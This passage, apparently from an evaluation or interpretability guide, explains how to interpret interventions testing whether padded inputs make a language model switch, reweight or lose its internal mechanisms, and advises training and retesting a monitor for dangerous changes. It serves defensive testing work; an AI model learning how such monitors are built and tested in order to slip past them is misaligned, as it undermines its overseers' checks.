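The interventions in steps 6 and 7 decide how to interpret a change:

| Result with padding, compared with the control | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The original mechanism loses almost all its influence and another takes over | Switch |
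| Both mechanisms still influence the answer, but in different proportions | Reweighting |
| The original mechanism has less influence and no other gains any | Interference |
| No difference from the control | No sign that the padding changed the mechanism |

The third result needs careful interpretation, because the model could have switched to a mechanism that was not among the candidates. If the answers that fit no candidate follow a pattern of their own, the team should look for another mechanism before concluding that the cause is interference.

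A tester without access to the weights can do only the first two steps, or the first three if the service allows it. These steps can show that a model is unreliable with padding, which is often reason enough not to deploy it in that setting, but they can't establish that the model's mechanism has changed.

If the team finds a dangerous change, it can train a monitor to detect that change, but it should test the monitor on inputs as long and varied as those in deployment. The team should also repeat the procedure for each new version of the model, because further training can almost entirely change which questions padding affects.
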